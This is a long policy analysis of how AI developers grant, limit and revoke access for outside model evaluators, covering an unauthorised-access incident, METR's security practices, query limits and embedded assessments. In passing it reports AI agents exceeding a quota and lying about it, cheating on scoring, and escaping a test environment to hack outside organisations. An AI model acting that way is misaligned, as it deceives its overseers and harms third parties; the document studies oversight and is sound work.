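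A server can also avoid confirming guessed model names by giving outsiders the same error whether or not a model exists. If it answers "permission denied" for a real model and "not found" for an imaginary one, an outsider can find out which models exist without having access to any of them.

### What other controls would have done

Separate permissions would have stopped the group at the moment of the guess. Other controls might have limited what happened next.

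Named accounts, which give each worker a personal login, would have made it easier to trace the requests to one person and cut off only that person. If a team shares a login, the vendor has to lock out the whole team, much as OpenAI apparently blocked all of its early Sora users. Named accounts would not have kept the group out, though, because the contractor could have lent a personal login as easily as a shared one.

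An approved-device rule allows logins only from computers that the vendor or developer has registered. This would have stopped the other members from signing in on their own machines, but the contractor could still have typed their prompts into Mythos on an approved laptop, or run a program that passed the prompts along, as the Sora protesters' web page did. It is unclear how the other members connected, so it is hard to tell how much the rule would have helped.

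An alert for hacking-related prompts would have missed the group, which reportedly tried to avoid detection by using Mythos to build websites. An alert for unexpected users would have worked much better, because if nobody at the vendor was supposed to use Mythos, the group's first request was suspicious whatever it contained.

Failed guesses at a model's name are also worth an alert. If the group made many attempts, as Doyle reported, it may have requested nonexistent models before the successful request. If every failed request triggered an alert, 300 evaluators who each mistyped a model's name once a month would set off about ten false alarms a day. Few of them would try five different nonexistent names in an hour, so alerts could start at that threshold.

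Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, recommended laying traps inside a system to detect an intruder's movements. His company sells this kind of technology, but a simple version would cost a developer little. The developer could set up a fake model with a name in the usual format, tell nobody about it, and investigate anyone who tried to use it.

Varadarajan also told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. That is a fair criticism of a written rule telling contractors to use only the models assigned to them, but not of separate permissions that a server enforces, because a contractor who ignored the rule would still get an error.

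Having fewer official partners would probably not have prevented the incident. The group reportedly got in through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, and nothing public suggests that this company was a Glasswing partner. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may be right about the general risk of such wide access.

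### How much the group's assurance is worth

The source told Bloomberg that the group was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them", and had not given Mythos any prompts about cybersecurity. This is plausible, since the channel existed to find unreleased models and getting into a famous one may have been enough for the group. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity for Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest.

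Still, the assurance has serious limits. One person was speaking for several others and may not have known what each of them had typed. The group also said it chose harmless tasks to avoid being caught. That is less reassuring than a refusal to do harm, because a member who came to believe nobody was watching would no longer have that reason.

Records of the prompts could show whether the use was harmless, but they may be incomplete. Breached.Company pointed out that the claim of harmless use comes from the group, not from Anthropic's logs, and argued that Anthropic may rely on what the vendor recorded. Whether it does depends on how the environment was built. If the model ran on Anthropic's own servers, Anthropic could have kept its own copy of the prompts, even if it needed the vendor to identify who sent them.

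The incident also provides little evidence about whether more dangerous people had access. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He was speculating, and offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. He does have a point that the method required little skill, and that a spy who got in would be much less likely to show Bloomberg.

### No published outcome

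Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. On 17 May, Tech Times still quoted only the April statement, and on 27 May *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still described some of the facts as unverified. It is also unclear when the group's access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had it, so it may have lasted more than two weeks.

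In June, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview after a US export order shut down other versions. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. This suggests that access to the preview could end for one organisation and continue for another, but it isn't evidence that anyone had introduced separate permissions for workers inside a vendor environment.

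In August, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about separate incidents in which its models had broken into three outside organisations from an evaluator's misconfigured test environment. They asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of that environment (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The same question would be worth asking about the vendor in the Mythos case, but the letter does not mention the Discord group.

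Kovacs (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, that Anthropic had introduced automated monitoring for misuse that works without keeping customers' data. Such monitoring might catch someone using a model to attack a computer system, but it would be less likely to catch an unauthorised person who asked for a simple website, unless it also checked whether they had permission to use the model.

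## Outside evaluators who test models remotely

In a remote evaluation, outside testers send requests from their own computers to a model on the developer's servers. METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the security procedures METR published in February show fairly well how such an evaluation runs. The procedures cover secrecy during a test in much more detail than what happens afterwards.

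### One evaluation, from contract to report

The developer and the evaluator first agree on confidentiality. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team also had to approve METR's public post about the results. Legal review can stop an evaluator from accidentally publishing a secret. Review by communications staff is harder to justify on security grounds, because they mainly protect the company's reputation.

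OpenAI then gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR would still have the guide and the answers after OpenAI revoked its API keys.

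METR started running the model on software tasks that it uses to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete. METR warned that the resulting measurement depended heavily on its own judgements in analysing the runs. Anyone who wants to check those judgements after the engagement ends needs the transcripts.

When the tests are over, the developer has to revoke the evaluator's keys, and the two sides need to agree on what happens to the transcripts. The evaluator wants to keep them to defend its findings, but the developer may want them destroyed because they can include answers from a model version it never released.

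### How METR keeps an unreleased model secret

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff put the level at the start of document and channel names so that nobody has to remember it. The most restricted end of the scale includes information about unreleased models, such as which developer METR is working with and when the tests take place.

Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR staff use it even when everyone knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Someone who stole METR's messages would therefore learn less than the hackers reportedly learned about Anthropic's model names from Mercor. The program that sends the requests presumably still needs the developer's real name for the model, so the codename gives less protection if the code is stolen.

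Only the researchers working on an evaluation can send prompts to the model and read its answers. METR also makes a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, which only those researchers can open. Without these separate copies, a change made for an unreleased model could reveal something about that model to other people, because METR's agents are public and its core staff can read its analysis code.

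METR enforces much of this with technical controls. Researchers log in through a central identity system that accepts only FIDO2, a phishing-resistant standard for physical security keys and similar devices. Most services also require an approved computer. An internal proxy, a server that passes requests on, checks a token with every request. Researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, a kind of check the vendor in the Mythos case seems to have lacked.

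Conversations are harder to control. METR trains new staff one to one, including mock questioning about secrets. It warns them that a calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and that saying they don't have access to one model can reveal, by elimination, which one they do have. It also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

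METR staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. This is sensible because the person who made a slip in conversation may be the only one who noticed it. METR gives no figures from the log, so outsiders can't tell how often its staff slip.

### Departing staff, keys and deletion

Only one line in METR's post bears on departing staff. METR says that its routine process for granting and removing access handles "the vast majority of changes", and that periodic access reviews back it up. The reviews presumably catch a few permissions that the routine process missed. METR does not give a deadline for removing a leaver's access or say how often it reviews access.

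METR also does not say where it stores the keys that developers issue, or when it deletes transcripts. It describes its approach only "at a high level", so it may well have unpublished rules on both.

What access someone keeps after leaving depends largely on where the developer's key is stored. If only the proxy holds the key, researchers never see it, and METR can cut off a leaver by closing one account. If researchers hold the key themselves, it can keep working from a leaver's home after METR closes the account. The developer could prevent this by accepting requests only from METR's network, or by replacing the key whenever someone leaves the evaluation, though it would have to rely on METR to report the departure.

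METR has a SOC 2 Type I security certification. This type of audit examines whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed as of a particular date, but does not test whether staff followed them in the months afterwards.

### Limits on time and on queries

A developer can depend less on the evaluator by building limits into the access itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose "time-bounded and rate-limited" access, so that an assessor could examine sensitive material, such as hidden reasoning traces, for a fixed period and with a cap on the number of queries. The paper is about internal audit, in which a company checks its own controls and reports to its board. Companies sometimes hire outsiders for this work, and the same limits would suit an outside evaluator.

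An expiry date ends access even if nobody remembers to revoke it. Until then, a query limit restricts how much anyone can copy, including someone who has stolen the key.

Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI gave Apollo rate-limited access to the reasoning traces of two models, o3 and o4-mini. The models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) shows why an evaluator would want the traces. In one of Apollo's tests, an agent raised its computing quota from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it. When an administrator asked about this, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit. The trace might show whether it had planned the lie or lost track of what it had done.

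Neither Gomez and colleagues nor OpenAI's summary of Apollo's tests gives the size of the query limit. The case is therefore a precedent for limiting queries, but it does not show how strict the limit should be.

An example with invented numbers shows how a limit works. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator read 500 reasoning traces a day for 14 days, and an average trace is 2,000 words long:

- **With the limit:** 500 × 14 = 7,000 traces, or 14 million words.
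- **Without it:** a program that sends 50 requests at a time, each taking 30 seconds, collects 100 traces a minute. Over 14 days that is about two million traces, or four billion words.

The limit prevents more than 99% of the possible copying. But if the developer sets only a daily limit and forgets to revoke the key, whoever holds the key could collect another 15,000 traces in the next 30 days, more than twice what the evaluation allowed. A total allowance of 7,000 would prevent this even if the key never expired. The developer also has to apply the allowance across all of an evaluator's keys, because an evaluator with five could otherwise collect 35,000 traces.

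Developers worry about bulk copying partly because of distillation, training another model on the first model's answers. A safe number of traces is hard to choose because it depends on what the copier wants the new model to learn. A query limit also does almost nothing to protect a secret that fits in a single answer, such as a trick for getting past a safeguard.

Strict request limits can also cause a test to miss rare behavior. If an agent needs 50 requests to attempt a task, 7,000 requests allow only 140 attempts. According to OpenAI, METR found that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in roughly 1% of its attempts. If every attempt carried the same independent 1% chance, an evaluator limited to 140 attempts would have about a 24% chance of seeing no cheating. With 500 attempts, which would take 25,000 requests, that chance would fall below 1%.

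A reasonable compromise is to limit only the sensitive material, in this case the traces. The evaluator could run as many attempts as it needed and see the ordinary answers, then use its allowance of traces to examine the attempts that looked suspicious.

### What an evaluator could take to the next developer

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they describe several ways a leak could do harm. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers) would learn how to get around the safeguards. Attackers could use that information if the evaluator stored it carelessly.

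The suggested safeguards come mostly from audits in other industries. They include temporary accounts that disable themselves, least privilege (giving each person only the permissions the task needs), encrypted file transfers, and records of who opened which files.

They also mention the damage to a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. This risk differs from the others because outside evaluators are there partly to inform the public about such behaviour, so a safeguard that reliably prevented the embarrassment would also suppress their findings.

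What evaluators remember is a particular concern because the same organisations often test competing developers' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic in September 2026, three months after METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's restrictions prevent a researcher on one evaluation from reading transcripts from another, but the same person could work on both in turn.

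Some of that transfer is useful. A researcher who finds that a certain prompt reveals a hidden ability in one company's model should try it on the next company's model. But telling the second company how the first trains its models would be harmful, as would unknowingly letting that knowledge shape advice. METR tells its staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information, which addresses deliberate disclosure better than unconscious influence. An evaluator could also assign different people to rival developers, but a small organisation may not have enough specialists.

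### A framework that treats lingering access as a risk of its own

The most detailed public work on securing evaluators' access comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

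One of their seven risk categories is "access persistence", in which an outsider's access stays active after the authorised period and an adversary exploits it. This is narrower than residual access because it requires an adversary. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to the risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

| Kind of access | Rating for access persistence | Concern |
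|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Someone slowly collects information over a long period |
| Changing the model's internals | High | Unauthorised changes continue |
| System settings | Medium | An intruder keeps a foothold in the infrastructure |
| Connected tools and software | High | Back doors in the tools give lasting access |
| Computing infrastructure | High | This access is the hardest to detect and revoke |
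| Reading internals, training data or evaluation data | None given | None given |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative and open to revision. The last row looks like a gap, since a former evaluator who could still open a folder of test results would learn about a model's weaknesses. It is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that access persistence amplifies threats across every type of access.

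Their example of access persistence is also weak. An Anthropic contractor left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning a model. They call this a misconfiguration, and the folder wasn't due to be closed at the end of any engagement.

Their proposed controls are more convincing than the example. They want developers to make credentials expire automatically and contracts to include expiry clauses. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for checking access regularly, working through a checklist when an engagement ends, and looking for dormant accounts. To prevent theft of the model, they also recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy data and that evaluators set policies on how long to keep transcripts. Dividing the work this way makes sense because only the developer can set an expiry date on its server, and only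 the evaluator knows who has left its staff.

### The UK and US government institutes

Governments also have evaluators that test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

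OpenAI gave both institutes early access to o3 and o4-mini, and AISI also tested an early version of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown both institutes details of how their safeguards work, including known vulnerabilities.

The terms for ending this access are less clear. OpenAI's summary of outside testing and Charnock and colleagues' paper describe what the institutes received, but not who closed their accounts or when. For example, AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its credentials could have kept working after the test ended. Hurel and colleagues' framework does not apply to the institutes, because it covers only private evaluators and independent researchers.

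A government may also be harder to cut off than a nonprofit. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes government access as the state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else. A developer can end a voluntary agreement but may hesitate to offend a government that could regulate it or buy its products.

### Why a fixed end date can prevent replication

Closing evaluators' access early improves security but leaves less time for testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less, including about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks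 or less usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

Once access ends, people outside the company may be unable to check the result. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets three conditions for an outsider to be able to repeat a developer's published safety evaluation: the developer named the exact version tested, that version is still available through the API, and the report describes the methods in enough detail. If the developer retires the version, the evaluation no longer meets these conditions, however detailed the report is.

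The public API does not normally offer model versions without safeguards. An independent researcher who doubted METR's results on the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore need OpenAI's permission to repeat the tests.

If METR kept its transcripts, another researcher with permission to read them could rescore the same runs under different assumptions without using the model. A contract that required METR to destroy the transcripts would rule out even this check. A developer worried about leaks could keep the transcripts on its own servers, and the evaluator could keep a digital fingerprint of each file to show later whether anyone had altered it.

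Revoking access does not have to prevent replication, which requires the old version of the model but not the old key. A developer could revoke every key on the last day, archive the version, and issue a new key with its own expiry date when somebody wanted to repeat the test. This would take some storage and staff time, and the developer would still have to be willing to issue the new key.

### The power to cut off a critic

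A developer that can revoke access at will can also use that power against an evaluator who embarrasses it. Even without revoking access during a test, it can decline to invite the evaluator next time, offer less time, or withhold the reasoning traces. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. OpenAI's approval of METR's post is an example of influence over publication, but is not evidence that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions.

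The threat is serious because evaluators need access to do their work. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, where people can no longer control an AI system. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its argument is plausible, since a model can hide things from someone who sees only its answers. An evaluator that lost its access would have to rely on the public version and whatever the developer chose to publish.

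It is hard to know how often this affects what evaluators write. An evaluator that softened a finding to keep its access would be unlikely to admit it, and a developer that ended an evaluator's access over an unwelcome finding could always cite security as the reason.

The developer also has a good argument, since it needs to be able to cut off an evaluator immediately if a key leaks or an employee misuses the model. Having to wait for an outside body's permission would have made incidents like the Sora leak worse.

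### Proposed remedies and how far developers have adopted them

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies that would reduce a developer's hold over its evaluators:

- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a favourable evaluator.
- Safe harbours would protect researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices.
- An accreditation scheme would certify evaluators, and a separate nonprofit would supervise them, with standards that the government approves.
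- New ways of paying for audits would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine.

Safe harbours would address retaliation most directly, but only if they protected researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. Accreditation would also help, because it would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a critical evaluator as careless with secrets.

Developers have adopted parts of this agenda. Signatories of the EU code have committed to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than the 20 business days. They also mention AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access. OpenAI has a setup guide for outside assessors, which suggests that it has begun to treat them as a regular group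 rather than negotiating every detail afresh. OpenAI has also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers who want more permissive models, though Hurel and colleagues point out that it does not cover other kinds of evaluation.

In May 2026, researchers found no shared international standard for outside access and described developers' decisions as ad hoc. The field has made some progress on vocabulary, since Hurel and colleagues use the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. METR's on-site work at Anthropic may give evaluators more time and information, but Anthropic still controls their access.

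A simpler remedy would be a contract that sets the end date for access before testing begins and allows earlier revocation only for listed reasons, such as a leaked key. The developer could still revoke access immediately in an emergency, but it would have to give the reason in writing, and the evaluator would be free to publish it. This would protect an evaluator during the current test, though the developer would not have to invite it back to test the next model.

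## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, at first for days or weeks. Since October it has had what appears to be an open-ended presence at Anthropic.

There is no public sign that any of these evaluators misused their access or kept it too long. But they learn much more than remote testers. The main proposal for keeping that knowledge from competitors is a cooling-off period, which would be hard to enforce in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

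### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks on site, looking for flaws in some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. The visit was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for another, so the access had a natural end.

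The evaluator left knowing about weaknesses that could have helped an attacker. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer can make knowledge of a flaw nearly useless by fixing it, and Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. A developer has no similar way to deal with what an evaluator remembers about how it trains its models.

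The OpenAI visits followed a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the team as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, a METR contractor at the time. If Greenblatt had left Redwood during the investigation, OpenAI would have had to hear about it through METR.

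The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They found gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. Charnock and colleagues note that the team also could not send prompts to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. So an evaluator can work in a developer's office and still have much less access than its employees.

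The records included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, too many for three people to read in six days. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in API credits. An access agreement should therefore cover the evaluators' software as well as the evaluators. If an agent reads confidential transcripts through an outside account, copies may remain in that account after the evaluators have returned everything else.

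### Six METR employees with Anthropic laptops

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

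News reports differ on what the six cannot see. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. An earlier Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes similar categories as information that Anthropic can redact from METR's publications, as does UA.News.

An evaluator who leaves METR has little to pass on about the architecture if Anthropic withholds it from evaluators. But if Anthropic only keeps it out of published reports, the evaluator may know it well and take that knowledge to another job. Anthropic may be doing some of both.

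Reuters gives no end date for the arrangement. It also does not report when METR's employees must return the laptops, who keeps their notes, or how quickly Anthropic closes the account of someone who leaves METR. The agreement between the two organisations may settle all of this.

As with a secondment, Anthropic has to close the accounts but depends on METR to report when an evaluator resigns. METR could also move someone to another project without anyone at Anthropic noticing that the person no longer needs access.

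An administrator can schedule access to end on the last day of a short visit, but an open-ended arrangement has no set last day. One solution would be for each person's access to expire every 90 days unless METR confirmed that they were still working on the project. If METR forgot to report a departure, access would continue for at most 90 days after the person left, and about 45 on average.

### Anthropic's three tiers

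METR has the deepest access in a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Reuters describes them as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| 3 | Employee-like access | Similar rights to tier 2 | METR |

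SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic said Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

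Under the tiers, the evaluators who know the fewest secrets have the least freedom to publish, which would make little sense if the only aim were to prevent leaks. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. That is a reasonable argument for checking a newcomer's facts, but the right of approval also lets Anthropic block a report that is accurate and embarrassing. SecureBio is also not a complete newcomer, since it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

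### Who decides what evaluators publish

Developers have a legitimate reason to check evaluators' reports for secrets before publication. The dispute is over how much they can remove.

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

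Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

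OpenAI did not specify in its reply how much it can redact. A company can limit what a report reveals without approving the whole report if it can remove anything it considers confidential. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

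That statement is fairly reassuring about the redactions but less so about the pressure on the evaluators. METR and Redwood acknowledged changing the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said they worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. No contract can remove that worry as long as developers choose whom to invite.

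METR's terms at Anthropic are better on paper. Anthropic told Reuters that it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If it did object, readers would at least know that something was missing and that METR thought it mattered.

Even narrow redactions can remove important information, because some trade secrets are also safety information. For example, Anthropic can redact details of model architecture, but Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure how changes in architecture affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. An evaluator who found that a new design made monitoring harder might have trouble explaining why without describing the design.

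Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require disclosure of the visit's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would be most useful to those with something to hide. Finally, they recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

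### Why working on site can be safer than using a remote key

A remote evaluator usually needs a credential that works over the internet, and attackers can steal it from the evaluator's computer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models, so the consequences were limited, but METR considered the theft a near miss and spent more on security afterwards.

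Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access is more dangerous. Someone who stole a credential for a model's internals might be able to copy its weights, remove its safeguards or insert a back door. When evaluators work on site, the developer can limit such access to computers it controls in its own building, escort visitors and restrict sensitive work to a secure room.

Managed laptops also simplify the division of responsibility. According to METR (2026), the organization enforces automatic updates and restricts which applications can run on its own computers. A developer that sends METR a key has to trust that these measures work, while a developer that issues the laptop can set the rules and check that they are followed.

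This argument is convincing if the evaluators get the same access in either place. It doesn't show that six people with employee-like access are safer than one remote tester who can only send prompts. The six can reach far more, so a mistake or a dishonest evaluator could do more damage.

The advantage also depends on where evaluators can connect from. If METR's employees can take their Anthropic laptops home and connect from there, a thief could steal a laptop much as they could steal a key. Anthropic could reduce this risk by allowing access to its most sensitive systems only from its offices.

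### What evaluators learn by being there

Charnock and colleagues concede that on-site evaluators encounter more proprietary and sensitive information than remote evaluators do. Some of this exposure is incidental, as when an evaluator overhears a conversation about an unrelated project or sees something on a colleague's screen. Employees may also say things over lunch that they would not put in a document.

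Much of what evaluators learn inside Anthropic and OpenAI is tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance or where they think its safeguards are weak. Evaluators keep this knowledge after the companies revoke their access.

Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated work to limit what they learn about it by accident. But this also reduces informal contact, which is one of the main benefits of being on site. An evaluator who works in a locked room and sees only requested documents loses much of the advantage over someone working remotely.

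Reuters reported that another measure under discussion would have the developer's employees observe evaluators as they work. METR has proposed private interviews with staff. The two ideas conflict because employees are less likely to criticise a safety system in front of a colleague who might tell their manager. A sensible compromise would be to supervise evaluators' work on sensitive systems but not their interviews.

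### Controls that evaluators and developers could agree on

Charnock and colleagues borrow most of their controls from ordinary computer security and from inspections in other industries. The main ones are listed below, together with something that each would miss:

| Control | How it works | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Managed devices | Evaluators work only on laptops that the developer issues and configures | A photograph of the screen |
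| Least privilege | Permissions match those of staff who do similar work | Misuse of a permission that the evaluator needs |
| Activity logging | The developer records what evaluators open and looks for unusual activity | Conversations |
| Agreed revocation terms | The contract sets out when and how access ends | Copies and memories |
| Limits on offsite copies | Staff check material before it leaves the company | Anything that an evaluator can remember and write down at home |
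| Escrowed notes | A third party keeps the evaluators' notes | Notes that an evaluator makes secretly |

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They also want the developer to grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse. On these terms, an evaluator with least privilege would still have more access than most people with temporary access. For a contractor who rates answers, least privilege might mean access to one model and one set of instructions.

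A contract would need to turn the recommendation for rapid revocation of access into a deadline. It could, for example, require METR to report a resignation on the day it happens and Anthropic to close the person's account within an hour of hearing. The same clause should cover a person who stays at METR but leaves the Anthropic project.

Patent lawsuits offer a good precedent for limits on offsite copies. When one side's experts need to read the other side's source code, they do it on a secured computer at the opposing lawyers' office. They can't take copies away, and someone logs each inspection. Researchers who use confidential health records work under a similar rule, in which staff screen their results before release.

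Escrow means giving something to a neutral third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. Suppose METR publishes a finding and Anthropic disputes it six months later. If a law firm had held METR's notes in escrow, METR could consult them at the firm to defend the finding, and nobody would have needed to keep confidential material on a laptop in the meantime. METR and Anthropic would need to choose a holder that did not depend on Anthropic for business.

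A court could also order an evaluator to hand over notes as evidence in a lawsuit, even years after the evaluator's access ended. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

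All of these controls can be excessive. A developer that reads every note and approves every request can learn what the evaluators suspect before they finish investigating. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this much control would undermine the evaluators' independence, or at least the public's confidence in it.

### Two kinds of cooling-off period

A cooling-off period can protect an evaluator's independence or a developer's secrets, depending on which jobs it rules out.

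A rule on where evaluators can work next has to stop them from joining the company they assessed if it is meant to protect independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic might write a gentler report about it. To protect secrets, the rule has to cover that company's competitors. An evaluator who moves from METR to Anthropic after assessing Anthropic brings little that the company did not already know, but one who moves to OpenAI could bring a lot that OpenAI did not know.

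The best-known precedent that Charnock and colleagues cite is US bank supervision. For one year after leaving, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from an institution they supervised. This protects their independence, but they can still join a rival bank the next day with whatever they have learned. A similar rule in US auditing stops senior audit staff from taking senior financial jobs at a client within a year.

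Charnock and colleagues cite the bank rule to support a bar on joining competitors. The rule was not designed to keep one bank's secrets from another, so it is a weak precedent for such a bar. But it does show that professionals will accept some limits on their next job, at least when they are narrow and last only a year.

If the same evaluators worked at several developers, a bar on joining a company they had assessed would overlap with a bar on joining its competitors. Under a bank-style rule, a METR employee who had assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI could join neither, so the rule would also keep the employee from taking one company's secrets to a job at the other. It would not stop the employee from joining a third developer, such as xAI.

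The length of the bar should also depend partly on what the person saw. A one-year bar after the six days at OpenAI would have lasted about 60 times as long as the visits, which seems excessive for someone who read transcripts from a single incident. A one-year bar is easier to justify for someone who has spent a year with access to most of a developer's safety work.

Reuters reported that negotiators were discussing a more modest rule that would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would prevent some accidental disclosures. But unless the rule also required a gap between assignments, an evaluator could finish at Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday, still remembering what they had learned at Anthropic.

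### California law and the cost of recruiting

California generally voids contracts that stop people from working in their profession, including clauses that keep former employees from joining a competitor. The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern the sale of a business. A clause forbidding a METR employee to work for OpenAI for a year after leaving would therefore probably be unenforceable in California.

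Employees in California can move directly to competitors largely because the state voids restrictions on doing so, and evaluators would benefit from the same law. This weakens one of the more attractive arguments for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators under strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be able to leave directly for a competitor.

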